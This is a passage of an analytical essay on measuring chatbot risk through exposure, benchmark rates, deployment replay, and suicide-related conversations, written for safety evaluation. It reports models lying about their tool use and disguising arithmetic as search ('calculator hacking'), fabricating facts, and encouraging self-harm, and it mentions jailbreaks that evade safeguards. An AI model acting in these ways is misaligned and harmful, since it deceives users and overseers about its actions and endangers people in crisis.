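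By exposure they mean the total opportunity for failure, such as miles driven, which is broader than exposure in ISO 26262. The argument applies to both, as an invented comparison of two chatbots shows:

| In one week | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful dose answers | 1,000 | 300 |
| All messages | 1 billion | 200 million |
| Dose questions | 50 million | 30 million |
| Harmful answers per million messages | 1 | 1.5 |
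| Harmful answers per million dose questions | 20 | 10 |

A does more harm in total, but B is more dangerous per message because its users ask about doses more often. For someone asking about a dose, A is twice as dangerous as B. A company could publicize whichever of these comparisons favors it.

A fair comparison of rates can also require similar conditions. Lin and colleagues discuss a comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 7.14 million miles. Knowing the mileage makes the comparison much stronger than a bare crash count, but the human drivers must also have driven in similar places and conditions. For the two chatbots, we would want to know whether A's users ask about more dangerous drugs than B's.

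Lin and colleagues' remedy is an "evaluation contract". The evaluator starts from the claim and specifies the outcome, the opportunities, the conditions of use, how the data were produced, and who had access to them. This would prevent someone from treating a convenient share from an economic study as exposure, but it does not tell the evaluator which claims matter. They describe the contract as conceptual and leave open how well it transfers from driving to other kinds of AI. The arithmetic transfers easily because any rate needs a denominator, but opportunities for a chatbot to cause harm are harder to define than miles.

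### Registered users in the EU AI Act

ISO tells engineers to ignore the number of vehicles when they rate exposure. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, makes the number of users a factor in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale.

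A model can fall into this category in two ways. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

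Passing 10,000 business users does not by itself make a model systemic, because the Act's recitals call for an overall assessment that also considers factors such as training data and input and output types. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, leaves Annex XIII unchanged and preserves the Commission's power to update the criteria without new legislation.

The number of registered business users is a crude measure of reach. A bank that offers the model to 20 million customers counts once, as does a translator who works alone. People who download a model and run it on their own computers may not be counted at all. The annex also doesn't cover what people use the model for, so two models with the same number of users count equally on this criterion even if one is used mostly to write poems and the other to give advice on medication.

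### When to use shares and when to use totals

The two approaches answer different questions. If M is the number of messages per week, s the share sent in a dangerous situation, and p the probability that such a message leads to harm, then the expected number of harmful events per week is

M × s × p

An exposure class contains only s. Reach affects M, together with how much each person uses the system.

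For role play on ChatGPT, M × s is 0.4% of 18 billion, or about 72 million messages a week. This is approximate because the share comes from a sample of conversations. If, for illustration, one role-play message in a million led to serious harm, the expected number would be about 72 cases a week, in a category that the automotive scale puts in its lowest numerical band.

A small companion app might handle 10 million messages a week, 40% of them role play. With the same probability of harm per role-play message, it would cause four cases a week. Role play would be classed as E4 on the app and E2 on ChatGPT, although ChatGPT would cause 18 times as much harm. However, an average message on the app would be 100 times as likely to lead to harm as one on ChatGPT.

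A regulator that can investigate only one of the two services should look at the totals and start with ChatGPT, and a health service preparing for the resulting patients should do the same. Someone deciding how reliable a role-play feature must be should ignore the size of the service, for the same reason that ISO ignores the size of the fleet. Within a single service, M is the same for every topic, so an analyst who knows p for each dangerous situation can use shares to find which causes the most harm.

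Individual risk also depends on which people are counted. Dividing 72 cases by all 700 million ChatGPT users gives about one in ten million per week. If only 2% of users engage in role play, their risk is 50 times higher, about one in 200,000. Many users never try role play, and including them in the denominator makes it look safer than it is for the people who do. Averaging over all drivers is less misleading for a common situation such as a wet road, because nearly every driver encounters it eventually.

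## Benchmark failure rates weighted by how often a request occurs

Usage studies like OpenAI's measure how often people bring up a subject, but not how often the model then fails. A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts with a scoring rule. Its result is usually the share of prompts on which the model misbehaved, regardless of how often people make such requests. A 2026 review of 210 AI safety benchmarks proposed multiplying this failure rate by how often the request occurs. This is the most explicit attempt so far to use observed frequency as exposure.

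### Weighting refusals by prevalence

The review team found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scores, and only 36 grade severity. A pass rate also depends on how many prompts of each kind the designers wrote. If a benchmark has as many prompts about extremism as about sexual content, both topics count equally in the pass rate, even if users request one far more often.

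To correct for this, the team calculates a "calibrated frequency":

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of a benchmark's harmful requests that the model declines. Prevalence is the share of real traffic that contains that kind of content. The team took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. They took prevalences from *WildChat* (2024), which describes the public collection of ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier. These results are for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024 that is long out of date, so the figures only illustrate the method.

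| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 120 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

A table in the main text of the review swaps the results for sexual content and violence, but its appendix has them right.

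The model refuses the top two categories at similar rates, but their calibrated frequencies differ almost tenfold because sexual content is much more common in WildChat. Prevalence is the measure of exposure here, and the other factor is how often the malfunction occurs.

Self-harm ranks lowest, but the formula doesn't include severity. Sexual content is about 1,050 times as frequent, so self-harm would be the greater risk only if one self-harm failure did more than 1,050 times as much harm as one sexual content failure. A reply that contributes to a suicide could conceivably do that much more harm than an explicit story written for an adult.

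The self-harm figure is also uncertain. All twenty models in the comparison have self-harm refusal rates that are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the benchmark used about 90 prompts and that Haiku failed on two. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.3% to 7.8%, and the calibrated frequency could be from 0.1 to 4 per 100,000 messages.

### When the two factors describe different requests

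Multiplying a failure rate by a prevalence gives the right answer only if both refer to the same kind of request. AIR 2024 consists of requests that a model should refuse. The WildChat figures come from software that flags messages for toxic content, and a flagged message may be a novelist's love scene or a question about a news report. If only one in five flagged sexual messages should be refused, and Haiku refused those as often as it did in the benchmark, its calibrated frequency would be 230 per 100,000 instead of 1,150.

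AIR 2024 scores a response 0 for compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for a refusal, and its refusal rate counts only the 1s. A failure rate calculated as one minus the refusal rate therefore counts every ambiguous answer as a failure. For self-harm, a refusal may not be the safe response, since someone who mentions suicide may need a conversation.

WildChat is also an unusual sample. Its creators ran the same toxicity filter on five other datasets and found higher rates in WildChat. They had offered free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to have their chats published, so these users may differ from ordinary ones. The review team acknowledges this bias and says it wants to show that even rough prevalence estimates can change how people read a benchmark, not to measure risk precisely.

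The team adds that the method preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but not once the categories are added up:

| Model | Average refusal rate in the four categories | Sum of calibrated frequencies, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90% | 1,280 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 2,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | 1,370 |

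Opus refuses more often than Llama on average, but it refuses sexual requests less often, and those dominate the sum. Choosing a model by this sum therefore means relying heavily on WildChat's 5.93% prevalence for sexual requests. A provider whose users rarely ask for sexual content should recalculate the sum with its own prevalences.

### An estimate of copyright liability

The review team extends the method to include consequences by estimating how much a platform might have to pay each year because users trick its model into infringing copyright. The platform is hypothetical, with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day. The estimate multiplies five factors:

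| Factor | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 1,000 × 10 × 365 |
| Share that are jailbreaks about copyright | about 0.95% | 9,845 of 1,039,785 WildChat queries |
| Chance that the model complies | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on the HarmBench benchmark |
| Chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment | about 0.2% | 3,944 US lawsuits a year ÷ 2 million takedown notices |
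| Loss per case | $31,591 | US court awards, 2011–2020 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The platform would see about 34,600 jailbreaks a year, of which about 207 would succeed. These would lead to an average of 0.41 legal cases a year, or about one every two and a half years. The average cost would be about $13,000 a year. The team rounds each factor to a power or half power of ten and gets $10,000.

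The second factor should be the share of queries that are jailbreaks multiplied by the share of those jailbreaks that concern copyright. The team had no data on the latter, so it used the share of all jailbreaks, as if every one concerned copyright. The team notes that this probably overstates the risk. If one in a hundred jailbreaks concerned copyright, the cost would be $130 a year. The estimate also leaves out copyright infringement without a jailbreak, which the team notes is possible, for instance by simply asking for the text of a paywalled article.

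The fourth factor has a similar gap. People send takedown notices after finding an alleged infringement, usually on a public website. A chatbot's reply to one user is private, and the copyright holder may never learn of it. The calculation should therefore also include the chance of discovery, which could be small.

The loss per case, by contrast, is too low. The $31,591 figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards raise a great deal. The team puts awards two standard deviations above and below the typical one at $2.9 million and $345. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, or $405,000, and the expected cost rises from $13,000 to about $165,000 a year.

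The team presents the estimate as an illustration and publishes its assumptions, which makes these corrections possible. But the measured benchmark result, 0.6%, affects the total much less than the guesses do. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with a model that fails half as often would halve the cost, while a better figure for the share of copyright jailbreaks could reduce it a hundredfold.

### Mental-health advice for adolescents

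The team's most detailed example concerns US teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. It estimates how many conversations of a given kind each platform handles in a month:

E = N × f × π × q

N is the number of teenagers who use AI for such advice, which the team takes to be 5.4 million. The assumed number of interactions per teenager per month is f, the platform's share of users is π, and q is the prevalence of the problem according to a national survey of high-school students. The "burden" of potential harm is then

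B = E × average of (σ × g)

where σ is the severity of a test scenario and g is how far the model's answer falls short of good practice, averaged over five measures of a therapist's competence. For severity, the team used a clinical scale from 0 to 3 and asked experts to convert the levels into numbers that can be multiplied: 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

These are the results for suicide attempts that led to injury. The last column is the burden divided by the number of interactions.

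| Model | Platform share | Answers rated below "good" | Monthly interactions | Burden | Burden per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ChatGPT) | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 0.52 |

The team reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the burden of Claude Sonnet 5, although the two give answers below "good" equally often. ChatGPT's larger share of users more than accounts for the difference, since it has 20 times as many interactions and a burden per interaction about a third lower than Claude's. Burden per interaction can differ even when the below-good rates are the same, because it also reflects how poor the answers are and how severe the scenarios are.

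A parent choosing a chatbot should look at the burden per interaction, which is lower for ChatGPT in this example. A parent who sees only the 14-fold difference could make the wrong choice.

The Gemini row is inconsistent with the formula. N, f and q are the same for all three platforms, so interactions should be proportional to platform share. ChatGPT has 783 interactions per percentage point and Claude has 767, but Gemini has 1,400. Gemini's share would have to be about 18% to match the others, or 23% if the column counts only interactions that received a below-good answer. If its listed share of 10% is correct, Gemini's burden is three or four times Claude's, not seven times as the team reports.

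Both π and q also describe people, while E counts interactions. The survey gives the share of students who attempted suicide and were injured, but the formula uses it as the share of conversations about such attempts. Teenagers in that situation might talk to a chatbot every night or never mention it. OpenAI's direct count of conversations that show signs of suicidal planning avoids this substitution.

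### Who receives the answer

Using a single failure rate per category also assumes that a given answer is equally safe for everyone. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safe for Whom?* with questions about health and money. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another language model rate the answers' safety from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a user profile written by someone who had worked in healthcare or financial advice. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with a chronic illness, heavy debts and little support, the rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

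Kempermann and colleagues did not check the ratings against a large set of human judgements, so the size of the drop is uncertain. However, the drop appeared with all three models and in both subjects. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not close the gap, even when professionals had picked the facts most relevant to safety.

If a benchmark is used to estimate risk, the users it assumes must therefore resemble the people who make the requests. Suppose 10% of people asking about debt are highly vulnerable, and that advice is unsafe for 30% of them but for only 2% of everyone else. The true failure rate is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 4.8%, but a benchmark that assumes users who are not highly vulnerable would give 2%, and a more accurate count of debt questions would not correct this error.

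### Dobbe's objection

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, objects to the whole approach. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on system safety, the study of how accidents arise from the interplay of technology, people and organisations. On this view, safety is a property of the entire system, including the model, the interface, the operators and the institution that deploys it, so a reliable model can still be unsafe. Dobbe even calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

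Dobbe argued that probabilistic risk assessment may be unsuitable for AI. The method breaks a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails and combines the probabilities. This works for valves that wear out at random, but many failures of AI systems come from interactions in which no part fails. Suppose a model always gives correct adult doses when asked, and a hospital makes it available on a children's ward where tired staff assume that it accounts for the patient's age. If the model's failure rate on its benchmark is zero, the estimated risk remains zero however often such requests occur.

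The review team replies that the same limitation applies to nuclear power stations and aircraft, which are also complex systems run by fallible organisations. Engineers in those fields know that probabilistic assessment is incomplete, but they use it to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. They then add safety margins and use other methods to look for hazards that arise from interactions. The team recommends the same combination for AI.

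This is a good defence of using the numbers to set priorities. If sexual content really is ten times as frequent as violent content, that is worth knowing even if both figures leave out some failures. The defence is weaker when the numbers are used to show that a system is safe. The designers of a nuclear plant know its parts and its purpose, and have records of how often its pumps fail. But as Khlaaf pointed out, nobody has defined the conditions under which a general-purpose model should work, so an assessor cannot tell how much of the risk the listed categories cover.

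The team also suggests that developers treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in actual use and add a safety margin. That would be reasonable if every error made the estimate too low, but some errors make it too high. The copyright estimate is too high because it treats all jailbreaks as attempts to infringe copyright, and benchmarks often consist of unusually difficult prompts. Adding a margin to such estimates would not make them more accurate.

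### Replaying real conversations

A company with access to its own traffic can avoid combining two datasets that don't match. OpenAI described a way to do this in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on four models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took users' conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about the use of tools. They used the share of replies with each problem as the forecast for the new model, then ran the same checks on real traffic after its release.

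The failure rate in the sample is already weighted by exposure, because common requests appear in the sample more often than rare ones. The rate is the sum, over all situations, of each situation's frequency times the model's failure rate in it. Nobody has to sort requests into categories or find a benchmark for each category.

Failure rates on difficult test prompts can be much higher than those in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model produced disallowed harassment on 17.8% of test prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. On replayed conversations, the estimate was 0.056% of replies, about 320 times lower. That estimate doesn't account for the other safeguards around the model. The benchmark formula would match it only if requests as hard as the test prompts made up about 0.3% of traffic and the model never failed on easier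 ones.

Difficult prompts can also miss a problem. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both passed every extremism test, but Williams and colleagues found that the rate of extremist content in real replies rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between the two models. A calibrated frequency based on those tests would have been zero for both.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

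| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases it covers. The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

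The ranking resembles the one the review team calculated for much older models, with sexual content well ahead of self-harm. But sexual content is about 30 times as frequent as self-harm in OpenAI's data, compared with 1,050 times in the review team's calculation. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because they use different models and definitions, and OpenAI counts replies that break its policies. They still suggest that the benchmark formula is better at ranking common problems than at estimating how much more frequent one is than another.

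#### How much the replay adds

Williams and colleagues compared replay with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The two did about equally well overall. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when behaviour changed, and was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult test prompts.

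The researchers then separated two sources of error. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again to measure how much the simulation distorts the rates, since the users' messages are the same. They also had it answer GPT-5.2's conversations to measure how much the difference in traffic matters. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without those, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

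This is some of the best evidence that exposure figures from one model can be used for the next, as they can for cars. It covers models released a few months apart that people used in similar ways, and the researchers warn against extending it to models with substantially new abilities. The sample also excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who did not let OpenAI use their data.

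A combined rate does not show exposure separately. If harassment appears in 63 of 100,000 replies, users may rarely ask for it and nearly always get it, or often ask for it and nearly always be refused. An engineer deciding how reliable refusals need to be would want to know which is happening. OpenAI could find out by also classifying users' messages.

#### Replay with public data

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use the public ones in WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic. Although the conversations were two to three years old, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. In the related tests by Williams and colleagues, the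 average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

These results somewhat support the review team's choice of WildChat as a stand-in for real traffic. They do not validate the calibrated frequencies, because Sheahan and Carroll measured failures on the WildChat conversations themselves, while the review team took failure rates from a separate benchmark. WildChat was also much less useful for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as for other behaviours. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

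#### Severe and rare failures

Most of these rates count every failure equally, but OpenAI has also combined replay with a severity scale. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models and rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Another model imitated the tools' responses so that the new model could not change live systems. Nearly all the misbehaviour was of low severity, with level 3 occurring in 0.01% of cases and level 4 in none.

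When a test finds no failures, the sample size determines how common the failure could still be. If a failure does not appear in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a failure at that rate would occur 90,000 times a week. That many mildly rude replies would hardly matter, but even one case of help with a mass-casualty weapon could be too many. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests for rare, severe failures.

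## Conversations about suicide and other personal crises

A harmful reply to someone who is thinking about suicide is a rare failure with severe consequences. OpenAI has published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking, so an analyst can use data to assign this situation an exposure class. These messages are a tiny part of ChatGPT's traffic, but they come from more than a million people a week.

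### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of crisis. The post gives only percentages, so the third column is based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that number earlier in the month the post was published, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

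| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show signs of more than one crisis, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, from the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026. If the first share had stayed the same, it would have equaled 1.8 million people a week. OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives no newer shares.

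The two suicide figures are based on different definitions. The user share covers people whose conversations contain explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Under the wider definition, the share of users would be at least 0.15% and possibly much higher.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of what each crisis looks like in a conversation, asked mental health experts to review them, and looked for matches in real traffic. It warns that small differences in method can change the results a lot when the event is so rare, partly because of false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 5,000, these false alarms would make up 0.02% of all messages, which is two-fifths of the suicide figure and twice the figure for psychosis or mania. OpenAI calls its numbers initial estimates that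 may change materially, and says later measurements may not be comparable. A rise from 0.15% to 0.2% could therefore reflect better detection.

For a time, there was no count of these conversations. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Without a count, an analyst would have had to follow ISO's rule of choosing the higher class when in doubt.

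It is less clear how often ChatGPT mishandles these conversations. In a test of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because models were likely to answer them badly, GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91%. ABC7 News reported the other 9% as how often ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help. Because the test conversations were not a typical sample, there is no basis for multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people to estimate that ChatGPT mishandles 108,000 users a week. OpenAI reports that undesired replies on suicide and self-harm fell by about 65% in real traffic, but it doesn't give the rate before or after.

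In the replay study by Williams and colleagues, 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in real use broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm. If all of these replies answered the 50 in 100,000 messages that show suicidal thoughts or intent, about 7% of such messages received a reply that broke the rules. This is a rough guess, and the true rate could be quite different, because the two figures come from different dates and definitions and a reply can break the rules without the user being suicidal, for instance in a story.

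### The ASIL rating

A model could malfunction by encouraging a suicidal user to harm themselves or helping them do it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations in which a chatbot and a user built on the user's false beliefs. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. These conversations had already gone badly wrong, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary users.

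The severity is S3 because the outcome can be death. Controllability seems to be C3, since the person who would have to disregard a harmful reply is in crisis and usually nobody else can see the conversation. C3 is also the cautious choice without data on what people do after such replies. If more than 90% of people would not act on them, controllability would be C2 and the rating would be one step lower.

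OpenAI has tried to involve other people by letting its teen version of ChatGPT alert parents, although ISO tells engineers to ignore safety mechanisms built into the item when they rate a hazard. Parents may also not hear in time. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), includes OpenAI's reply that alerts can take hours to become active after the accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had triggered an alert.

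The exposure class depends on the method. By share of messages, the figure is 0.05%, which is under 1% and therefore E2. Adding 3 for severity, 3 for controllability and 2 for exposure gives 8, or ASIL B.

ISO's frequency method is based on how often the situation arises for most users. If an entirely different 0.15% of users were in crisis each week, 52 × 0.15% = 7.8% of users would have such a week in a year, and any overlap between weeks would lower that percentage. At least 92% of users would therefore have no such week that year, which fits E1, "less than once a year for the great majority". The sum is then 7, or ASIL A.

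Exposure is arguably better estimated by frequency here, because a model that has learned to respond badly to suicidal users already has the fault when a conversation starts. Counting occasions raised the exposure class for the reversing car with a dead sensor from E2 to E4, but it lowers the chatbot's class to E1, the same as for jump-starting a car. A potentially fatal malfunction then gets the least strict integrity level.

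### Which part of the rating is wrong

Both ratings seem too low, but errors in OpenAI's shares cannot be the main reason. The true share of messages would have to be 20 times OpenAI's figure to reach E3. The class would still be E2 if half the flagged messages were false alarms, or if the detector had missed half the real cases.

Leaving out the number of people, like leaving out fleet size, protects the users of small services. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning each week on a companion app with 2,000 users, that would be three people, and a harmful reply would be as dangerous to them as to anyone on ChatGPT.

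The count matters for other decisions, such as how many people a crisis line should employ. If one in 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 million users in crisis called a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, crisis lines would receive 12,000 more calls a week.

The main fault is the averaging over users. Unlike drivers, nearly all of whom meet a wet road eventually, most ChatGPT users may never write about suicide, while some may do so every day. The weekly share of 0.15% is compatible with two extremes:

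| | Different people every week | The same people every week |
|---|---|---|
| People in a year | 62.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Weeks in crisis per affected person | 1 | 52 |
| Class for the typical user | E1, ASIL A | E1, ASIL A |
| Class for an affected person | E2, ASIL B | E3 or E4, ASIL C or D |

The table assumes 800 million users throughout the year. In the left-hand column, an affected person might have a few such conversations during a single bad week, which fits E2. In the right-hand column, they have at least one every week, which is E3, or E4 if the subject comes up almost every time they use ChatGPT. The true pattern is presumably somewhere in between, but the typical user's rating doesn't help locate it because it is the same in both columns.

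### A few people with many conversations

A lawsuit against OpenAI describes a case near the right-hand end. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it became his "closest confidant" over months and thousands of interactions (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content without intervening (Ars Technica, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). At the average share of 0.05%, a user would send 377 such messages in about 754,000. The average ChatGPT user, who sent about 26 messages a week in mid-2025, would take more than 500 years to send 754,000.

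A single case cannot show how common such use is, but there is broader evidence that emotional use is concentrated. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, combined an analysis of ChatGPT traffic with a 28-day randomised trial. Most users in the sample had fairly neutral or practical conversations, while a small group of very heavy users often had emotional ones. This does not establish that the heavy users were suicidal, or that ChatGPT had made them emotional.

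Teenagers' use varies similarly around the average. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI says teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, which is over 12 times the daily average. Readers cannot tell from these figures whether the teenagers in that small group are doing homework or talking about wanting to die.

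The way suicidal messages are distributed among users affects each person's risk, even if the expected total of dangerous replies stays the same. Suppose one in 10,000 replies to these messages is dangerous, and failures are independent. Someone who sends five such messages in a year has a 0.05% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply. For someone who sends 2,000, the chance is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. The expected number of dangerous replies is the same whether 400 people send five messages each or one person sends 2,000.

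In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations and to make the model respond properly when someone starts a new chat after expressing suicidal intent in an earlier one. If the failure rate rises as a conversation goes on, heavy users send more messages and also face more danger with each one.

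Counting single messages can also miss the danger. A question about a medicine may look harmless in a new chat, but not if the user wrote about wanting to die the day before. In May 2026, OpenAI therefore introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spanning several conversations, safe responses on suicide and self-harm improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. The result suggests that part of the risk depends on the person's recent history, which a share of messages does not measure.

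Just as the machinery rule counts exposure per shift, an analyst could get a better measure by looking only at the weeks when a person is in crisis. If someone uses ChatGPT for homework for most of the year and then writes about suicide every day for three weeks, exposure during those weeks is E4. With S3 and C3, that gives ASIL D.

ISO 26262 assigns a safety goal the highest ASIL of any situation that leads to it. It does not tell engineers to rate the most exposed group of users separately, but applying the same rule to groups of users would be a modest extension. Everyone uses the same model, so the developer cannot build one version for the people who will be in crisis next month and a less careful one for everybody else. The strict rating would apply to a narrow goal, such as "do not encourage or assist suicide", and need not cover how well the model writes essays.

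A strict goal also does harm if the model starts treating ordinary sadness as an emergency. OpenAI checked for this when it tested safety summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. The result is encouraging for this safeguard, but an average over everyday chats might not reveal a problem for people who want to talk about grief.

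### Personal problems in Claude conversations

Personal conversations can go wrong in ways other than a suicidal crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. They define disempowerment as a user coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. One model removed conversations with nothing relevant in them and those in which users had malicious aims, and a stronger model graded the rest.

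They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone believed or did afterwards. The grades were none, mild, moderate and severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic would be mild, validating a questionable belief moderate, and confirming a delusion severe. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, which still allows many disagreements about whether a case is moderate or severe.

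Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. Measured as shares of use, both would be E2. If there are 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assume, these shares would amount to about 76,000 and 300,000 conversations a day.

Potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on healthcare and wellness and on society and culture. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The subjects with the highest rates together made up a smaller share of conversations than software development did.

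If every subject had the same failure rate, software would account for 40% of the risk. But software's measured rate is below 1%, so its problem cases make up less than 0.40 × 1% = 0.4% of all conversations. The rate for relationships is 8%, so if they had the 1.9% share they have on ChatGPT, their problem cases would make up 0.019 × 8% = 0.15% of all conversations. That is more than software contributes if software's rate is below about 0.4%, even though software has 21 times as much traffic. Usage shares are still needed to calculate risk, but they are a poor guide to it when failure rates differ this much.

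Vulnerability raises the rate further. Sharma and colleagues generally found more potential for disempowerment, and more evidence of actual disempowerment, when signs of vulnerability were more severe. This adds to the effect of a small share of users sending a large share of the messages. For illustration, suppose 1% of users send 20% of messages about personal problems, and replies to them fail ten times as often as replies to others. That 1% would then receive 0.2 × 10 / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 71% of the bad replies.

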